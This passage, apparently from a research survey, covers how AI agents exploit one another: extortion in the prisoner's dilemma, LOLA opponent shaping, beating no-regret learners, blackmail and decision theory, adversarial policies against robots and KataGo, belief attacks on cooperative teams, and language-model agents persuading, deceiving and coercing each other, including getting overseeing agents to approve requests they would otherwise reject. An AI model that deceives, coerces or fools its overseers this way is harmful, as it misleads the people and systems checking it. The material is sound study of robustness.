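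Extortionists also do badly against each other. If each player's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so each player gets 1. The mathematics site The Aperiodical describes two such players as stuck in constant defection. Two players who use tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying each other's last move, get 3 each. This fair strategy belongs to the same mathematical family and has an extortion factor of 1.

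People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer players. The extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one when the games were long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. A person who knows that the opponent is a program may reasonably doubt that it will back down.

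### Shaping how an opponent learns

Press and Dyson worked out their strategy with algebra, but an agent can also learn to steer another learner. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method, LOLA.

Suppose that two agents have policies set by adjustable numbers, θ₁ for the shaper and θ₂ for the target. V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards they can expect under those policies. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings and changes its own policy in whichever direction most increases its reward:

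change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁ is the gradient, or slope, with respect to θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the reward it will get after the target's next update. It assumes that the target is an ordinary learner with step size η, whose update will be Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). For a small update,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Foerster and colleagues then take the slope of this with respect to θ₁, treating the last factor, ∇₂V₁, as constant:

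change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The extra term is the product of two effects. ∇₂V₁ is how much the shaper gains when the target's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much the shaper's policy alters the direction in which the target learns.

Two versions of the contract example show what this term does. In both, y is the buyer's chance of signing.

- **Better contracts:** the seller chooses the chance x that a contract is good, and a good contract costs it 4 to supply. The seller gets y(5 − 4x) and the buyer gets y(20x − 10).
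- **Punished refusals:** every contract is worth −4 to the buyer, and the seller chooses the chance x of inflicting a loss of 5 on a buyer who declines, at a cost of 1 to itself. The seller gets 5y − x(1 − y) and the buyer gets −4y − 5x(1 − y).

If x and y both start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, the gradients for the seller are as follows:

| | Better contracts | Punished refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −2 | −0.5 |
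| Seller's gain from more signing | 3 | 5.5 |
| Effect of x on the buyer's learning | 20 | 5 |
| Extra term (0.1 × the product of the two rows above) | +6 | +2.75 |
| LOLA gradient | +4 | +2.25 |

A seller that follows the ordinary gradient lets quality fall in the first game and punishes less in the second, because quality and punishment cost it money. A LOLA seller improves its contracts in the first game, which benefits the buyer. In the second game it punishes more often, and once x passes 0.8 the buyer learns to sign contracts that are bad for it. The same formula produces cooperation in the first game and coercion in the second because it accounts for how the buyer learns but gives no weight to whether the buyer gains.

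In both games, the seller exploits the buyer's learning rule without changing it, because the buyer treats the seller as a fixed part of the environment. In the second game, the seller would gain nothing by punishing a buyer that never learned to sign, but an ordinary learner can't take this into account.

The outcome also depends on the opponent. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent earned more than its opponent when that opponent was an ordinary learner, but two LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, attribute the difference to whether both agents are aware of each other's learning. A shaper can extort an ordinary learner because that learner adapts to whatever terms the shaper sets. When both agents are shapers, neither simply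 gives in, and extortionate terms leave both with the score for mutual defection. Each can then gain by offering terms the other has reason to accept.

An ordinary learner may still be better off with a shaper than without one. Meulemans and colleagues note earlier findings that adding one learning-aware agent to a group of ordinary learners often helped everybody, because it kept the group out of mutual defection. The target of an extortioner likewise gets 1.91, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection but less than it would get from fair cooperation.

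LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this is wrong when both agents use LOLA. It describes their behaviour as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. The term that LOLA adds to the learning update to shape the opponent can even push both agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached.

The original method also needs the target's parameters, although the shaper can estimate them by watching the target's behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues remove this requirement. They treat a long series of games, with the target's updates in between, as one large game, and train the shaper to maximise its total reward over the series. Ordinary learners usually update on a batch of many games, so a single move has little influence on what they learn, and the method therefore adds up these small influences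 across the batch. Since the shaper learns from observed play alone, a target can't protect itself by keeping its parameters secret.

### Learners with a guarantee

Some learning rules come with a mathematical guarantee of good performance. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round:

regret = maxᵢ Σₜ (rᵢ,ₜ − r(t))

Here rᵢ,ₜ is what action i would have earned in round t, and r(t) is what the learner actually earned. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on, even if an opponent picks the rewards to hurt it.

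Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much an opponent can gain from knowing that it faces such a learner. They call this opponent the optimiser. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimiser could get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, and letting the learner choose its best reply. They prove that the optimiser can get at least about this much per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. Whether it can get more depends on the learning rule and the game:

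| Learner | Can the optimiser beat the Stackelberg value? |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret rule, in a game where the two payoffs always have the same sum | No |
| Any no-regret rule, if the learner has only two actions | No |
| A mean-based no-regret rule, if the learner has three or more actions | Yes, in some games |
| A no-swap-regret rule | No |

A mean-based rule almost always plays an action whose total past reward is the highest or close to it. Many popular methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and common versions of EXP3. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) adds Hedge and online gradient descent to the list.

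Deng and colleagues use the game below to prove that such rules are exploitable. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's. The 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It can't achieve this by commitment, because a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle. If the optimiser commits to Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

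Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner's running totals are what each action would have earned so far:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 rounds of Top | +5 | −500 | 0 |
| After 500 more rounds of Bottom | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner settles on Left during the first half, and the optimiser loses nothing in those rounds. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left's total falls below zero within a few rounds, which leaves Right with the highest total. Middle is now the best action, but its total is so far behind that it doesn't catch up until the last round. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly the whole second half, and the optimiser gets about 2 in each of those rounds. Over both halves, the optimiser averages about 1 per round, compared with 0 from commitment.

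The learner ends with about 0, which is as much as any single action would have earned, so its guarantee holds. But it could have earned almost 500 by switching from Right to Middle in the second half. Every reward it saw was genuine and its learning rule never changed, so the optimiser exploited only the weight that the rule gives to old evidence.

Swap regret measures this kind of loss. For each action the learner played, it asks how much more the learner would have earned by replacing that action with another one in the same rounds. In the example, the learner's regret is close to 0 but its swap regret is close to 500. A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, and Deng and colleagues show why this protects it:

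1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played a particular action, such as Right, and work out the average mixture of actions that the optimiser played in them.
2. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be nearly its best reply to that mixture.
3. The optimiser could have got the same result by committing to the mixture, so it averaged no more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds, apart from a vanishing amount.
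4. The same is true for every other action, so the optimiser can't beat the Stackelberg value overall.

With only two actions, having no ordinary regret is enough to ensure no swap regret. Swap regret adds only the option of exchanging both actions at once, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from always playing one action and always playing the other. A standard construction also turns any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one, so designers of learning agents can get the stronger guarantee.

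*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimiser earns substantially more than its Stackelberg value, although the game may need many actions. Some of these learners may still be hard to exploit in practice. Deng and colleagues describe the optimiser's best plan against a mean-based learner as the solution to a steering problem, in which the optimiser pushes the learner's running totals from one region to another. They leave open how to compute that solution.

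The protection has limits. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the optimiser's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and that the protection requires stronger conditions in games with private information or several stages within each round. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that an optimiser facing two no-regret learners, rather than one, may get less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners needn't settle on a Nash equilibrium between themselves.

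No-regret learning can also lower a player's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Regret is calculated by holding the other player's past moves fixed, and defecting always earns more than cooperating against fixed moves. A no-regret learner that faces Press and Dyson's extortioner therefore ends up defecting almost every time. It escapes the extortion but gets 1 per round when it could have had 1.91. It would also defect against tit for tat and miss out on mutual cooperation.

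### Threats and the advantage of refusing

If a target has low swap regret, an optimiser can't earn more from it than it could by committing to a strategy, but commitment can also be a way to exploit the target. For example, an exploiter might threaten to make the target lose 8, losing 1 itself, unless the target gives it 5.

| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter has committed to punish refusal | Target −5, exploiter +5 | Target −8, exploiter −1 |
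| Exploiter makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once the exploiter has made the threat and is certain to carry it out, the target does better by paying, because it loses 5 instead of 8. If the exploiter carries out the threat with probability r, a target that refuses loses 8r on average, so paying is better whenever r is above 5/8. A target that decides each case separately will therefore pay every committed exploiter it meets.

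An exploiter that decided each case separately would not be a danger. After a refusal, punishing the target would lower the exploiter's payoff by 1 and gain it nothing, so it would not punish, and a target who knew this would refuse. The exploiter needs some way to commit itself to punishing refusals, such as a reputation to protect or a program that it can't stop.

That commitment is worth making only if the target is likely enough to pay. If the target pays with probability q, the exploiter expects to gain 5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1, which is positive only if q is above 1/6. An exploiter who knows that a target refuses more than five times in six therefore does better not to threaten it, so a predictable refuser may never face a threat or lose anything. A predictable payer loses 5 to every exploiter who finds it.

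Refusing helps the target only if it influences the exploiter's earlier decision to make the threat. If the exploiter committed itself before it knew anything about the target, or can't tell refusers from payers, refusing can't prevent the threat, and the target loses 8. Suppose that a share f of exploiters threaten everyone and the rest threaten only payers. For each exploiter it meets, a payer loses 5 and a refuser loses 8f on average. Refusing is therefore better if f is below 5/8. If f is 0.2, for example, the refuser loses an average of 1.6.

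The threat itself is coercion, since it changes only the target's options. But a threatener who chooses victims by predicting who will pay also takes advantage of how they decide. Whether this is exploitation depends on whether paying in such a case is a mistake, which decision theorists disagree about.

### Do some decision theories invite blackmail?

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action whose effects it expects to be best, while under evidential decision theory it should choose the action that, taken as evidence, would lead it to expect the best outcome. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) illustrates the difference with an AI system that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself. The evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, whereas the causal agent defects because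 its choice has no effect on the copy's.

Both theories recommend paying a committed exploiter because, once the threat has arrived, paying both causes a smaller loss and is evidence of one. Critics conclude that an agent known to follow either theory invites blackmail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory, in 2017, partly to deal with such problems. An agent following it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a particular answer everywhere, including inside an exploiter's prediction of it. If the exploiter predicts perfectly and threatens only those who will pay, the answer "refuse" leads to no threat and no loss, while "pay" leads to a loss of 5, so the agent refuses.

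Evidential decision theory has a further weakness. In 2015, Soares and Benja Fallenstein gave several examples of agents that are open to blackmail because of the decision theory they follow. In a simplified case of this kind, a house has a one in ten chance of a burst pipe, which would cost its owner 8. A stranger knows whether the pipe has burst and can predict the owner perfectly. The stranger sends a letter demanding 5 if exactly one of two things is true: the pipe has burst, or the owner will pay. The stranger explains this rule in the letter.

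An owner who receives the letter can infer that the pipe is intact if they pay, for a loss of 5, or that it has burst if they refuse, for a loss of 8. The evidential agent pays because paying is evidence of the smaller loss, even though it doesn't affect the pipe. Its average loss over all cases is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3, compared with 0.8 for an owner who always refuses. The causal agent refuses because paying has no useful effect, and the functional agent refuses too.

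Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that an agent can deal with ordinary threats by committing in advance to refuse them. Before any exploiter has appeared, a causal agent can see that becoming known to refuse would cause it to receive fewer threats, so by its own theory it should give up the ability to comply. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss agents that give up options in the context of disarmament, where each side must be able to verify the other's last step before taking its own. A commitment to refuse threats must also be verifiable, because a secret one deters nobody. Such commitments may be easier for software than for people, since others can sometimes read its code. But the agent has to commit before the exploiter acts, and it may not foresee every kind of threat.

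A causal agent may also have a reason to refuse after the threat arrives. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can send $10 to another. The money triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. A selfish recipient would return nothing, so the sender would send nothing. But a recipient who might be a simulation, run by the sender to predict what the real recipient would do, has a reason to return a good share.

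A target can reason in the same way about a threat. Suppose it cares about what happens to the real target, and let s be the chance that it is a simulation the exploiter is running to find out whether a threat would work. Refusing prevents the real threat if it is the simulation, but leads to a loss of 8 if it is the real target. The average loss from refusing is therefore 8(1 − s), while the loss from paying is 5 in either case if the real target would pay too. If s is one half, refusing is better because the average loss is 4. The weak point is the value of s, because philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities to being each copy of itself, as Conitzer and Oesterheld explain.

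The main objection to functional decision theory is that it can require the target of a threat to accept a loss of 8 when paying 5 would avoid it. Being an agent that refuses may be useful, but a target that has already received a threat no longer gets that benefit. The first academic philosophers to discuss the theory publicly were mostly critical of it. Its defenders answer that exploiters look for targets that would pay once threatened, so a target can't keep the benefit of being a refuser while planning to pay if a threat arrives.

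Functional decision theory still recommends giving in to some exploiters. If the exploiter committed itself without considering how the target decides, no answer the target gives could have prevented the threat, so the theory recommends paying 5 to avoid losing 8. Exploiters therefore have a reason to commit early and ignore all evidence about their targets, and targets likewise have a reason to commit to refusing before exploiters do.

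Game theory alone doesn't determine who wins this race. In the table of threats and payments, one Nash equilibrium is for the exploiter to threaten and the target to pay. Another is for the target to refuse to pay and the exploiter to leave it alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld regard the choice between equilibria as an important and understudied problem for AI systems, partly because each agent may hold out for the equilibrium it prefers. If both do that here, the target refuses to pay and the exploiter carries out its threat, so the exploiter loses 1 and the target loses 8.

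## Experiments with agents trained to play games

Games are convenient for testing exploitation because the rules determine what each player wants, so the score shows how much a player loses. For the same reason, the experiments below concern what the target believes about the game and how it chooses its moves, and none of them changes its preferences.

Many of the target agents learned by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Real training does not remove every weakness, even though a copy can take advantage of any mistake it discovers. It falls short of idealised versions of self-play, which converge to a Nash equilibrium and so leave nothing to exploit in a game with a winner and a loser.

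### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. They stopped each target from learning further and trained an opponent against it for 20 million steps. The opponent got a reward only for winning. It could observe the target's actions but had no access to the target's network.

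In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while a blocker using the adversarial policy won 86% of the time. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

Strange, unfamiliar behavior by the blocker wasn't enough on its own to defeat the runner. Gleave and colleagues tested a blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp, and both won less than 1% of the time. In a penalty shootout, however, random and limp goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time, so some of the adversary's success there may have been due to a weak kicker.

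Another possibility is that the blocker's body was in the way. To test this, the researchers kept the same blockers but hid them from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate if the runner sees it | Blocker's win rate if the runner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

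Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner hurts the runner, but hiding the adversarial blocker lets the runner win 99% of the time, so the adversary wins because the runner sees it. A rational runner could have ignored the sight of the blocker, just as the buyer could ignore a seller's report, so this runner has a fault in how it responds to accurate observations. The fault could be a false belief about what the blocker will do or a bad rule for moving its legs. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the runner's network turns observations into movements without a separate output for its beliefs.

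The attack worked less consistently in sumo, where a player who falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it, but the adversary beat two others only 62% and 45% of the time, which was worse than ordinary opponents managed. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to confuse its target (15 instead of 24). Another possible explanation is that four-legged wrestlers are harder to topple.

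As a defence, they trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers, but training it against ordinary blockers as well mostly prevented this. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner. These new adversaries won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, which is closer to outplaying the runner than to confusing it.

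### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so greater skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

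KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attackers could get the network's output for any position but couldn't see its weights. They trained their adversary against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak ones that did little search, because an untrained adversary would otherwise lose every game and learn very little.

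The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo had. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

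They repeated the attack on this protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. Developing the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 95.7% of games against the protected version playing with 4,096 visits, and 97.3% against the original version. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

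The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateur players could beat the adversary easily. A player who was generally stronger than KataGo wouldn't lose to amateurs, so the adversary is exploiting a fault in KataGo.

KataGo also provides better evidence than the robots about which part of the target is at fault, because its network has a separate output that estimates its chance of winning. In games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated this chance at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary therefore benefited from a false belief in KataGo's world model. It did so without lying or hiding anything, since both players can see the whole board. Searching further ahead, which is part of the decision procedure, corrected the belief in some games but not in most.

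People could also reproduce the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the method against several other leading programs. The trained adversary, which based its moves on a model of KataGo, transferred less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

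### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first) from positions containing the ring. By May 2023, the original adversary could win none of 50 games against an updated network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against updated versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of games against that same network at 4,096 visits.

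Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first of the two others, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. In the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which might not share the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each finished defence.

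| Target | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Ring | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of practice on ring positions | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| Same | 4,096 | New ring | 65% |
| Same | 65,536 | New ring | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further practice | 4,096 | New ring | 75% |
| Same | 65,536 | New ring | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | New ring | 59% |
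| Same | 65,536 | New ring | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | New ring | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no apparent gain. KataGo would need to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the trap.

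All the other attacks were variations on the ring, and a human could stop them about equally easily by capturing the small group inside the ring first. But training KataGo on one variation didn't protect it from others. The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional network wasn't the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that plays only opponents that judge positions as it does has little reason to explore the positions they all misjudge. However, the transformer played worse than KataGo, and developing the attack on it took more than four times as much computing power as training it.

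The defences did make attacks harder. Against the network from the nine-round contest, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This protection reduced the network's ordinary strength, and the original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually produce a secure program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate for other games, MADRID, which doesn't have to train an adversary to search for situations that a set of agents handles badly.

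KataGo remains very hard to beat in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 after months of study. Shin had a two-stone head start and said that even with it he couldn't be confident of winning consistently. By contrast, the researcher who used the ring attack had given KataGo a nine-stone head start. The matches took place years apart, so they don't compare the two methods directly. Shin thought KataGo's reluctance to take desperate risks when behind was a weakness, but he won the deciding game by calmly taking territory, which would work against many opponents.

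### Disturbing a team's beliefs

The adversaries in these games could act only within the rules. Other researchers have given the attacker direct access to what a target observes or believes. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied this approach to teams by altering one member's observations instead of controlling an opponent.

In a preliminary working paper, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) altered the agents' beliefs themselves. In their game, two players each receive one of 12 items, which the other can't see. Each then sends one of 12 messages, and both privately request a trade. Both score 1 if their requests match the items they hold, and 0 otherwise. The messages have no meaning at first, so the players must develop a code.

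The players learned by a method that uses public beliefs, which are the probabilities that an observer would assign to each player's item after seeing all the messages. During training, the attacker used its knowledge of the players' network to change these probabilities by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in the direction that would do the most harm. There were five training runs at each setting and five without an attack.

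Without an attack, nearly every pair reached an average score of at least 0.99 after about 1,000 episodes. The attacked groups reached that score much less often, and even the smallest change made a statistically significant difference to their scores. This directly tests an attack on the world model, because the attacker changed the beliefs while the items, messages and rewards stayed the same.

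But a change of 0.3 to a probability is large, and the experiment had no group whose beliefs received random changes of the same size. It therefore doesn't show how much of the damage was due to the attacker's choice of direction. The attacker also gained nothing, so this was sabotage and not yet exploitation. As an example of how someone might profit, the paper describes a mediator who secretly prolongs a dispute to sell something that becomes more valuable as talks drag on.

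Fujimoto and Pedersen also propose, but don't test, an attack on large groups whose members respond to an average of everyone's observations. Suppose 100 agents each report a number. If an attacker raises every report by 0.1, the average rises by 0.1. Independent random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the average by about 0.01.

Newer attacks are designed to make teammates disagree. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the idea with combat games, where a team often does best if everyone attacks the weakest enemy together. To do that, they must agree on which enemy is weakest. Suppose three teammates can each do 15 points of damage, and two enemies have 45 and 46 points of health left. Together, the teammates can eliminate the first enemy in one turn. But if an attacker makes only one teammate see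 47 instead of 45, that teammate attacks the second enemy, and both enemies survive.

This method is a black-box attack, which doesn't need access to the agents' networks. The paper focuses on games in which teammates see different parts of the scene. Coordination in these games depends on compatible beliefs about things that some teammates can't check, but the small overlap between their observations also makes the attack harder.

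Imani and Lan (2026) extend the argument to groups of drones in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*. They argue that a team built to tolerate noise will also tolerate small deceptions, because each altered observation looks plausible on its own. An attacker could time these deceptions for when the drones hand over tasks or revise their plans, and a team that learns from the results might then reinforce the error. This is a position paper with no experiment, so it does not estimate how likely such a failure is.

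### Scores from opponent shaping

A frozen target can't learn from its defeats. It also can't pick up bad habits from an exploiter, so opponent shaping works only on targets that are still learning. The shaping method with the clearest published scores is LOLA, in which an agent adjusts its own policy to steer its opponent's next update.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other −3. They compared LOLA with ordinary learners and with a second-order version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. The scores are averages per round, with earlier rounds counting slightly more.

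| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | Ordinary | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

LOLA outscores the ordinary learner, but whether this counts as exploitation depends on the baseline. The ordinary learner gets −1.54 against LOLA, which is better than the −1.99 it gets against another ordinary learner but worse than the −1 it would get from steady cooperation. Relative to mutual defection, LOLA gains 0.72 and its opponent gains 0.46, a ratio of about 1.6. This split is much milder than that of Press and Dyson's extortioner, which gained three times as much as its target.

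An ordinary learner would do better by switching to LOLA, whichever of the two methods its opponent uses. A LOLA learner has no similar reason to switch to the second-order version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. The second-order version gains no advantage over an ordinary learner, and even against LOLA, where its assumption is correct, it scores −1.17, compared with −1.04 for plain LOLA.

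These agents could calculate exactly how a change in policy would affect each score. When they had to estimate this from play, pairs of LOLA agents did somewhat worse, averaging −1.17 instead of −1.06 over 50 runs. The share of agents that learned tit for tat fell from 81% to 66%. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that the tit-for-tat result applies to "tabular" policies. Here, such a policy consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

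In a tournament against other learning methods, LOLA had the highest average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma but finished in the middle in matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. The only policy that an opponent can't exploit in matching pennies is to choose each side half the time. Pairs of LOLA agents nearly always learned this policy, while ordinary learners settled into predictable choices.

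A harder test used a grid on which red and blue coins appear. The red and blue agents each get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took both colours equally often, so the pair's combined score averaged 0 points per coin. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80% of the time, which raised the average to 0.6. When they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour, they did so only about 60% of the time, and the average fell to 0.2. Both players used the same method in each run, so these results measure cooperation between LOLA agents rather than a LOLA agent's ability to exploit an ordinary learner.

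Later methods mostly repair faults in LOLA's learning rule. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping, which blends LOLA with a rule that has strong convergence guarantees. *COLA* corrects LOLA's mistaken assumption about opponents that also use LOLA. An agent that is stable against other shapers could still have a weakness like KataGo's. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searched more widely would find a way to exploit LOLA.

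### Exact losses, narrow targets

In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player's exploitability is how much more it loses to the opponent best able to beat it than it would if it played perfectly. A perfect Go player would win at least half its games if the players swapped colours each time. An adversary that beats KataGo 97% of the time therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points of win rate.

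The true shortfall could be larger, because an adversarial policy may not be the worst possible opponent. A defence can look strong only because the attack was weak. The network from the nine-round contest lost 4% of games to one adversary at 4,096 visits, but 59% to another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can gain, so a low score counts as a loss only relative to a chosen baseline.

These experiments are precise because their targets can do so little. KataGo can't receive a bribe, believe a forged letter or decide that it no longer wants to win. Its vulnerability shows that a highly skilled agent can still misjudge unusual positions, but it doesn't show how often or in what way agents with wider abilities would fail.

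KataGo's network also doesn't change when it loses, so the adversary exploits a fault without altering its target. The attack on public beliefs did alter its targets, and LOLA changes its opponent's policy through the opponent's own learning. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing also protects the model from opponent shaping, but an attacker with a copy can search it for weaknesses indefinitely, and any attack it finds will keep working until someone updates the model.

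## Experiments on persuasion, deception and coercion between language-model agents

A language-model agent takes in text that may contain another agent's evidence, lies or threats, whereas a Go program takes in little more than the position on the board. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language-model agent can steer another by persuasion, deception or coercion.

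### Defining influence by how it works

Research on how AI systems influence people often relies on two tests. One is covertness, or how far the person is unaware of the attempt. The other is control, or how much freedom to decide the person keeps. Smith and colleagues argue that neither test carries over easily to AI targets. To say that a language model was unaware of an attempt, or that it lost its autonomy, one has to make assumptions about subjective experience and autonomy in AI systems that nobody yet understands well. They therefore define three kinds of influence by how each one acts on the target's decision:

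- **Persuasion** supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, so that it comes to prefer the requested action.
- **Deception** supplies false information, so that the target reasons from false premises.
- **Coercion** threatens and imposes costs, so that the target complies to avoid them. An AI system need not suffer for this to work, as long as it depends on something that the influencer can damage, such as its access to tools or its performance record.

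An observer can check a transcript for false statements and threats without deciding what the target experienced. But persuasion, deception and coercion don't match up with an agent's beliefs, preferences and decision procedure. Deception acts on the target's beliefs, and coercion acts on its circumstances. Persuasion covers everything else, including honest evidence, appeals to what the target wants, and tricks that exploit errors such as the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing with something because one has already invested in it). A high persuasion score therefore doesn't show which part of the target changed, or whether the influencer exploited it.

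Every model that Smith and colleagues tested could get overseeing agents to approve some requests they would otherwise have rejected. In two other experiments, neither agent had authority over the other.

### Negotiating a meeting time

In the first of these, two assistants, each acting for a different manager, have to agree on a meeting time. They choose from eight slots, and each sees only its own manager's calendar. Each manager has one preferred slot, some acceptable ones, and some that clash with other appointments. In all 50 pairs of calendars, one manager's preferred slot clashes with an appointment of the other's, and only one compromise slot is acceptable to both. The influencer scores 1 for its manager's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for one that clashes or for no agreement.

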